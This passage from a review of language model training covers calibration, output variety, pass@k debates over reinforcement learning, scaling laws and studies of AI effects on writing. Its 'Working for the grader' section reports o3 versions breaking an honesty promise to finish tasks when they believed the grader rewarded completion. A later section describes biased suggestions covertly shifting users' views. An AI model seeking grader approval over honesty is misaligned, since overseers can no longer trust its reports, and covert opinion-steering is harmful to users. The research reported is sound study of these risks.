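But the loss can't be the only cause. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on example answers makes models noticeably overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The two results are compatible, because a low loss on example answers should produce good calibration only on text like those examples. Label smoothing, which stops training from pushing the correct token's probability to 1, reduced this overconfidence with almost no drop in accuracy. Post-training can also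 make a model less consistent. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than its base model to how a question was worded.

### Variety

The rewarded model in the example never gives answer B. That is useful when A is more likely to be right. But a request for a story or a name for a cat has many good answers, and a model that always gives the most probable one leaves out the rest.

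On NoveltyBench, a test of how many different and original answers models give, leading models produced significantly fewer than human writers did. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and related work, and reports that variety fell at each stage of alignment training, from fine-tuning on example answers to preference optimization, and that larger models can be less varied than smaller ones. The first drop, during fine-tuning, happened under the next-token loss, so part of the cause must be the example answers, which cover a much narrower range of styles than the web does.

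Preference training doesn't have to reduce variety among equally good answers. In theory, when training maximises reward with a penalty for drifting from the base model, two outputs that earn the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model. The narrowing therefore suggests either that the rewards favour typical answers or that real training departs from the theory.

Some of the best-known examples of models giving similar answers are weaker evidence about post-training. GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60 percent of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. But people also favour 7, so the pattern could come from the training text, and only a comparison with the base model could settle it. The failure is clearer with a biased coin. A model told that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time can repeat the figure correctly, but its simulated flips don't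 match it.

### Hallucination and sameness as miscalibration

Hu and colleagues propose treating all these failures as kinds of miscalibration. In each case, they compare what the model produces with what it should match:

- *Probabilistic* miscalibration is a failure to follow a stated distribution, as with the coin.
- *Semantic* miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and correctness, which includes confident hallucinations.
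- *Distributional* miscalibration is a narrowing of the range of valid answers.
- *Metacognitive* miscalibration is a misjudgment of the model's own competence, such as spending thousands of tokens on 2 + 3.

Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal", and that limit is important because the problems it diagnoses can have opposite causes. A base model can produce false birthdays because it is calibrated, as the lower bound on hallucination shows. It counts as miscalibrated in their sense only because the sentence it writes sounds certain. With homogenization, by contrast, the base model matches the variety of its training text fairly well, and later training pulls it away.

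The framework also needs a target distribution, which is easy to specify for a coin flip but much harder for stories. Matching the variety of web text would also bring back its clichés, so someone has to decide which kinds of variety are worth keeping.

### New skills or better odds

Whether outcome-based reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new is harder to establish. It might only make the model more reliable at things its base could already do on a lucky try. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

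1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an invented example with two problems, training raises a model's success rate on problem A, but the model stops finding a solution to problem B that it previously found only rarely.

| Model | A, per attempt | B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is more than four times as good on the first try, and yet it can solve fewer problems.

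Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1), but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

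They concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind stays within the limits of the base model. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the score at every k. Distillation normally uses the next-token loss, so in this comparison the added abilities came from prediction on better text.

### Replies to the pass@k result

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Training typically gives a model eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100 percent. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, at the expense of rare solutions to other problems.

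Researchers tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of others that it had solved before. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem is beyond a model, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. When the researchers focused most of the training on problems with no successes, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) on a 2025 mathematics competition rose to 63 percent, compared with 53 percent for the base model and 47 percent after standard training. The competition has only 30 problems, so these scores differ by two to five problems.

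Other replies come from experiments with longer training or more attempts per problem. An NVIDIA model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped improving after about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised this to 512 attempts, and the model began improving again. The paper's analysis suggests that an update can accidentally lower the probability of correct answers the model didn't happen to sample, and that taking more samples leaves fewer such answers. A plateau may therefore reflect the training recipe, though a higher score alone doesn't show that the model can now solve problems its base model never could.

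*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares a model fine-tuned on worked solutions with the same model after reinforcement learning, giving each k attempts per problem. On a mathematics competition, the advantage from reinforcement learning shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128. On a programming test, where programs must pass tests and guessing rarely works, the advantage was still 5 points at k = 128.

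The most informative reply comes from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), a study that controlled everything its models had learned. The researchers pretrained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on such problems but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those and on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model had almost always failed. To raise pass@128, the training problems had to be just beyond what the model could reliably solve. This explains much of the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily.

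Reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by first training on 20 solutions from a teacher model, chosen near the limit of what the student model could solve. Three rounds of this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, however, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

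### Long tasks and new proofs

The distinction between new skill and better odds becomes less clear when a task has many steps. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million tries, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. In practice it can't do the task, although every step is within its ability. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in 36 percent of tries.

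In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in agents that write code, call tools and play a simple game over many turns. Here the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, but their individual actions had not improved on average. Given the same situation, the trained model chose the better action in only 47 percent of cases in programming and 43 percent in the game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67 percent and 66 percent. Training had mainly improved recovery from errors, and the trained models' advantage shrank or reversed when the agents had few turns.

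Training a model on its own attempts can teach it to recover from mistakes, which teacher forcing does not do. This partly addresses the concern that a text predictor's mistakes accumulate.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). No proof existed for the models to copy, so pretraining does not limit models to arguments people have already written down. The proof doesn't show which stage of training made it possible. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts. But if the base model gave each step a reasonable probability and still needed billions of attempts to assemble the proof, it would mean little to say the proof was already within its ability.

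### Working for the grader

Post-training may also change a model's goals. A model trained with rewards could learn to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what users or developers want. This is hard to detect because both goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late point in one run of reinforcement learning without safety training, and fine-tuned each on synthetic documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave each model coding tasks that it could complete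 only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, so the gap between the two conditions is more meaningful than either rate.

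A later version might just be better at applying what it has read, which could widen the gap. But that wouldn't explain why the model favoured the grader over the leadership, since the documents described what both wanted. The model learned its beliefs about the grader by predicting text, and reinforcement learning had apparently made it act on them.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase, and doubt that a wider range of training tasks will prevent it, because a competent reward-seeker scores well on all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The intuition is that a trick useful in only one of 100 environments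 is reinforced only there, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them.

### What remains of the predictor

Good calibration and variety weaken once training stops rewarding a match with text, but the model's knowledge is more durable. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-4B about facts that are often obscure. Its first answer was right 13 percent of the time, but the right answer was among its most probable candidates 32 percent of the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes it much easier to elicit facts that a model has but doesn't give first. The trained model's advantage over the earlier one narrows when each is given 256 attempts, which suggests that the earlier model already had most of these facts.

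Skills depend on pretraining in a similar way. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues presented the same kind of arithmetic in a second setting, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over, even though half of its training examples used that setting. When pretraining included 1 percent, limited to the simplest problems, reinforcement learning carried the skill over up to the hardest level.

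The bias towards probable text also persists to some extent after post-training, as the tests of o1-preview showed. These findings suggest that post-training easily changes which of its possible answers a model gives, but builds on the knowledge and basic skills from pretraining much more often than it replaces them.

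## Whether better prediction brings greater ability

Developers try to lower a model's loss on text because they expect a better predictor to be better at useful tasks too. This expectation holds well when comparing models trained on the same text, but much less well when the models were trained on different text.

### How loss falls with size and data

Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss of a large model from the losses of small ones. The most widely used form comes from the 2022 paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model:

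L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the published exponents as 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

In an earlier scaling law, published in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of text, while the Chinchilla paper found that both should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how carefully to tune small models. Such choices can be expensive. Czech and colleagues calculate that a popular fitting method, applied to the published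 data for Meta's Llama 3, overestimates the best amount of training text by about 60 percent. For the largest Llama 3 model, that would waste 6.5 percent of the computation, or about $1.4 million.

For a current fit, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trained models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and got

L = 1.75 + 500/N^0.34 + 710/D^0.31

By this formula, a model with 200 million parameters and 4 billion training tokens has a loss of about 3.25. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 2.46. Another tenfold increase in both would lower it by only 0.37 more.

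In the formula, extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau and colleagues found that it helps large models more, so they raised the sum of the two shrinking terms to a power, which was 0.31 for these runs. This change cut the average error on three larger runs from 5.2 to 0.7 percent.

This change also lowered the estimate of E from 1.75 to 1.14. In theory, E is the entropy of the text, which is the lowest loss a model can reach. None of the runs came close to it, so we can't determine its value from the data, and we don't know how much further prediction can improve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving E out makes the estimated exponents far too low.

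Researchers also disagree about why loss follows power laws. The usual explanation is that the frequencies of facts and skills in text follow a power law, and networks learn the common ones first. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents come from the softmax function and the network design, and that the text mainly affects A and B. They predict a data exponent of one third and point out that Chinchilla's was 0.28 as published and 0.37 in a replication. Both are fairly close to a third, but they differ too much to rule out many other theories.

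### Models with equal loss

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not what the model can do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examines how the two are related. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had trained on.

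On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this improvement. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but on the exam questions the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead.

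*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints, or copies of models saved during training, to examine what determines how loss on ordinary text relates to loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training text shifted this relationship substantially, while changing the model's size, the optimizer, or the architecture from a transformer to Mamba had little effect. All the models were trained on next-token prediction, so the test loss that accompanies a given loss on ordinary text depends on the training text as well as the objective.

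Loss on the correct answers can also fall without any gain in accuracy. One Mamba model never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, although this loss fell smoothly. The model may have been learning that the correct answers were plausible English, which was equally true of the wrong ones.

### Compression as a measure of ability

Researchers convert the loss to bits per character to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. If tokens average four characters, a loss of 2 nats per token is 2/(0.693 × 4), or about 0.72 bits per character. The model could compress the text to roughly this size, not counting the space needed to store the model. Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter used nearly the same unit.

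Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how well 31 public models compressed recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. Models that needed fewer bits to encode the text tended to score higher on 12 benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.93. A straight line predicted average scores with a typical error of about 3 points.

The models differed in developer, design and training text, which makes the result more general than Du and colleagues'. But models trained with more computation are usually better at both compression and benchmarks, so the correlation doesn't show that better compression caused the higher scores. The correlation was also much weaker when the text didn't match the test, for example when the researchers compared compression of web pages with mathematics scores. Compression therefore looks more like a measure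 of skill in the area the text covers than a measure of general intelligence.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear correlation when they repeated the coding comparison with newer models. They then used a wider range of programming languages and tasks, and briefly trained every model to answer in the expected format. The training made a large difference to some models. StarCoder2-3B, for example, gave 136 empty answers on one test before it and 1 afterwards.

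With these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the *logarithm* of the score. Equal drops in bits per character therefore multiplied the score by about the same factor, instead of adding the same number of points. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve.

Huang and colleagues studied only base models, because a model tuned to answer questions no longer compresses arbitrary text well. They left open how well a base model's compression predicts its ability after post-training. That question matters because reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task without changing its pretraining loss.

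### When lower loss doesn't help

Scores on individual tasks are often much less predictable than average scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Huang and colleagues found a much more regular pattern, perhaps partly because they included only well-trained models that already had the abilities being tested.

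Some irregularities come from how researchers run the test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models' losses were too similar.

The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions asked in conversation. The RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on web text, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on computer code. This may be because RedPajama contains more code, which would lower a model's loss on code without helping it much in conversation.

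Lourie, Cho and colleagues recommend using loss to compare network designs only when the training text is the same. They tested this on two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale the network's internal values. Models with equal loss had similar scores on several easy tests, whichever version they used. However, developers can't use this method to choose the training text, which has a large effect on ability.

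### What the average hides

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose that one token in 1,000 decides the answer, and a model's probability for the correct token rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The mean loss falls by

(1/1,000) × ln(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.0007 nats

The probability the model gives to the tokens that matter has risen from about one half to nearly one, but the loss has barely changed. Even the improved formula from Videau and colleagues was off by an average of 0.3 to 0.7 percent when predicting the loss of new runs. At a loss of 2.5, that is an error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02, more than ten times the improvement in loss.

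The same drop in loss can come from a change that hardly matters. If 1 percent of tokens belong to routine phrases in web pages, raising their probability from 0.5 to 0.535 also lowers the mean loss by about 0.0007 nats, so the mean alone doesn't show which change occurred.

This is consistent with the finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities. Models trained on the same text seem to get better at predicting common and rare tokens in roughly the same order, so their average loss indicates how far they have progressed. Training on different text can change that order.

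### People and models at the same game

Skill at prediction does not measure intelligence, since the language models of a few years ago predicted text better than people did but were less intelligent. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 60 people guessed the next token in passages of web text, seeing the correct token after each guess, much as in Shannon's game. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, beat every participant.

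Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored 26 to 32 percent. The gap between people and models was much smaller on tokens that were whole words, so part of the difficulty may have been the unfamiliar way models divide text.

Models are trained to assign a probability to every possible next token, not only to guess the most likely one, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 participants instead saw two candidates, one from the real text and one from a small version of GPT-2, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than the small GPT-2. This evidence is weaker, because the participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are often bad at expressing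 uncertainty in numbers.

People nevertheless wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to estimate the probability of every plausible one. A predictor also scores better if it gets details right that readers hardly notice, and if it knows about far more subjects than any one person can remember. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a model can predict the next token well and still plan poorly.

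The result supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting text can be harder than writing it, and that human performance is not an upper limit. It also shows that a system can be superhuman at prediction without being superhuman, or even very competent, at much else. Loss is useful for comparing similar models, but it is a poor way to compare the abilities of people and models.

### Predicting text, doing a task and affecting a person

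The studies of loss and benchmarks compare how well a system predicts text with how well it performs a task. They do not measure the system's effect on the person using it.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write a letter demanding the return of a deposit. Skill at predicting text means giving high probability to the words of letters that tenants really wrote. Skill at the task means writing a letter that states the law correctly and asks for the right amount. (Forecasting whether the landlord will pay is a different task again, even though people also call it prediction.)

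When a language model drafts a tenant's letter, it can affect whether the deposit comes back, whether the letter still sounds like the tenant, and what the tenant believes about the law. These effects depend on what the tenant would have written alone and on whether anyone checks the draft. If a better-written letter makes the tenant less likely to check it, a wrong deadline could do more harm than it would in a clumsy letter.

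## Studies of effects on writing

To find out how a language model changes people's writing, researchers need to know what the same people would have written without it. In experiments, they give a model to a randomly chosen group of writers and compare that group's writing with the writing of those who didn't get it. Studies of published text can cover millions of documents, but they have to use writing from before chatbots were common to estimate what people would have written without them.

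### Predictive keyboards

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each caption 12 photographs on a touchscreen keyboard that could suggest words. The suggestions came from a small language model trained to predict the next word of image captions. The model had no access to the photographs, so it could only suggest wording typical of captions. For four captions the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for four it showed none, and for four it showed them only when the model's confidence was fairly high.

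The researchers counted a word as predictable if the model would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions. With suggestions always visible, 61 percent of the words were predictable, compared with 55 percent without them. People used about as many predictable words either way, but with suggestions they used roughly one fewer unpredictable word per caption.

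One possible reason is that suggestions make people skip words. Someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested, taps it, and never types "green". Of the captions written without suggestions, 69 percent had at least one place where this could have happened. Saving effort doesn't fully explain the result, because people wrote their longest captions when they had to type every letter.

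### Better stories that are more alike

Newer models can suggest ideas as well as words. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, some could ask for up to five, and the rest had no help. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had used AI.

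Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than unaided stories, and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, which included how well a story suited its audience and how likely a publisher would be to develop it. Writers who had done poorly on a test of creativity gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

But the stories also became more alike. The researchers computed an embedding (a list of numbers) for each story and compared it with the average for the other stories in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.9 points with one idea and by 0.7 with up to five. These increases are small, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only about 8 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using the model but readers get a narrower range of stories.

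Other studies found similar narrowing, though not always the gain in novelty. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a crowdsourcing challenge in which people working with AI produced less novel solutions than people working alone, but their solutions scored higher for feasibility and value. The narrowing may be greater when a model writes the whole text. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found that human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

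### Indian and American writers

The words likely to come next in one group's writing may be unlikely in another's. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans were asked to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Just over half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

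The first food suggested to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Writers often ignored these suggestions. None of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided chose sushi, and only three of the 36 with suggestions did. The suggestions more clearly affected how writers described their choices. For example, unaided essays about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while essays written with suggestions focused on sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

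With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (the maximum is 1), a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Suggestions moved Indian essays towards unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays towards unaided Indian ones by only 0.12. A simple program that guessed the writer's country from the email alone was right 83 percent of the time when writers had no suggestions and 60 percent when they did. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

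The evidence for greater similarity is weaker than it appears from the reported statistics, because the test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent even though the essays came from only 118 people.

Suggestions also raised the variety of words within each Indian essay to the American level. So the vocabulary of a single text can become more varied while texts by different people become more alike.

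### Suggestions that carry an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether a language model's writing suggestions can change what people think. They had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided, and the others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that favoured one side. People who saw suggestions were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the side the suggestions favoured.

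In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unaided group. The unfavourable assistant shifted opinions the other way, and both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. The assistants most influenced the posts of people who wrote quickly, but even posts that took four to six minutes to write leaned the same way as the suggestions. Few participants noticed the bias, and even when the suggestions opposed their own views, only 30 percent said the suggestions were unbalanced.

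The researchers created this bias with a hidden instruction, and it did not come from next-token prediction. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model still tended to continue in the writer's direction, so the researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such instructions, a text predictor may be more likely to reinforce a writer's opinion than to oppose it.

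Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Those who saw biased suggestions from GPT-3.5 ended up almost half a point closer on a five-point scale to the position the suggestions favoured than those who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so new information alone can't explain the shift. Yet about three-quarters of those who saw suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (Science News).

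The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions. Seeing the suggestions may have been enough to influence them. But this group wasn't chosen at random, and its members may have had different views to begin with.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the model's help again moved towards its side, while those of the unaided group didn't move. Neither warning some people about the bias before they wrote nor telling others immediately afterwards reduced the shift. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar result for messages about policy. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after the writing task,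 so nobody knows whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use.

### Estimating AI use in published text

How much these effects matter outside experiments depends partly on how many people write with models. Programs that try to detect AI writing in a single document are often wrong, so researchers estimate the share of AI-assisted documents in a whole collection from changes in word frequency. Let q be the share of documents that contain a certain word, h the share that would contain it if nobody used a model, and m the share among documents written or edited with a model. If β is the proportion of AI-assisted documents, then

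q = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (q − h)/(m − h)

Researchers can count q and estimate h from earlier years, but they can't observe m directly. Liang and colleagues estimated it from texts they generated with models. For early 2024, their estimates ranged from 7 percent of papers in Nature Portfolio journals to 17 percent of computer science preprints. The results depend heavily on the models and prompts chosen. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) notes that two studies using this approach estimated 18 and 35 percent for the same set of abstracts.

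Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated the minimum share of abstracts that language models had processed, rather than the share itself. They examined 15 million biomedical abstracts and used each word's trend in 2021 and 2022 to project its frequency in 2024. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. If models caused this excess, they must have processed at least 5.2 percent of abstracts. Combining many such words raised the minimum to 13.5 percent. The COVID pandemic had also changed the vocabulary of abstracts, but mostly by adding words for new subjects, whereas the excess words of 2024 were nearly all stylistic. For example, "delves" was 28 times as common as projected.

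Holzwarth and colleagues turned this minimum into an estimate. They used such a large set of marker words that nearly every AI-assisted document should contain at least one, which makes m almost 1. Among about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, the estimated AI-assisted share rose from 19 percent in 2023 to 77 percent in 2025, and reached 89 percent in December 2025. In samples of equal length, the figure for that month was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections. A single edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count as AI-assisted, so the 89 percent is not the share of text that models wrote.

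The estimate also depends on an accurate forecast of how people would have written without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98.9 percent of papers contain a marker word and that 90 percent would have done so without AI. The estimated share is then 0.089/0.1, or 89 percent. If 93 percent would have done so without AI, the estimated share would be 84 percent. The estimate would be too high if people pick up words from models and use them in their own writing, and too low if people avoid words that have become known as signs of AI.

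*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) interprets excess words only as a minimum share of abstracts whose wording departs from the earlier trend. Lists of marker words also go out of date. In MDPI journals, "crucial" appeared in 3.5 percent of abstracts in 2022, 9.9 percent in 2024 and 7.9 percent in 2025, while "enhance" kept rising (*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026)).

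Holzwarth and colleagues found one sign that papers are becoming more alike, which widespread use alone doesn't show. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers contained far fewer of the marker words than papers from English-speaking countries, but by 2025 they contained nearly as many. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar change in the vocabulary of the Indian writers they studied.

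### What makes the writing more alike

Next-token prediction trains models to find likely words, but whether their suggestions make people write alike also depends on how the system chooses what to suggest. Suppose 40 percent of people would call the figure in a photograph a "man", and half of all people accept whatever word a keyboard suggests. If the keyboard suggests "man" to everyone, the share who write it rises to 70 percent. If it instead draws each suggestion at random from accurate probabilities, it suggests "man" to only 40 percent of people, and the share who write it stays at 40 percent.

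Good prediction therefore doesn't have to reduce the overall variety of writing, but showing everyone the most likely words, as Arnold and colleagues' keyboard did, reduces it. Their model wasn't trained on human preferences, so variety can fall without preference training.

Post-training may still narrow writing further, since it reduces the variety of models' output. In a study that *One Tool, One Taste?* also describes, Padmakumar and He found that essays written with help from an instruction-tuned model had less varied content. They found no significant reduction when people wrote with GPT-3, a base model. This is the most direct evidence that post-training contributes, but instruction tuning uses both example answers and human preferences, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

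The training text matters too, because even random draws from accurate probabilities would suggest Christmas to Indian writers too often if most of the text came from Western countries. Each group's writing would then move towards the average of the training text, even if the writing as a whole stayed varied. GPT-4o's suggestions fit this explanation, because they were Western by default but became Indian once the writer supplied Indian context. However, Agarwal and colleagues didn't test a base model, so post-training could also have contributed to the Western default.

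Using several models may not restore variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Post-training could narrow each model's answers without making different models agree. For example, Hu and colleagues report that one version of Llama 2 strongly favours 5 when asked for a random number, whereas GPT-4o favours 7. Agreement between models suggests a shared influence, which could be similar web text, similar post-training, or training on each other's output.

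### Designs that keep more variety

How people work with a model also matters. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI and another with ChatGPT. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working. In the first, ChatGPT planned, wrote and edited the story, and the student only accepted or rejected its work. In the second, the student planned the story and ChatGPT wrote it. In the third, the student and ChatGPT worked together throughout.

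Stories that ChatGPT had planned were less varied in genre and content than those from the other two groups. Their quality ratings also worsened by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale relative to the group that worked together throughout. Keeping students involved in the planning didn't take more time overall. All three groups used ChatGPT, so the differences came from how students worked with it. However, students in the group with the least varied stories weren't allowed to contribute any ideas, and people rarely choose to work that way.

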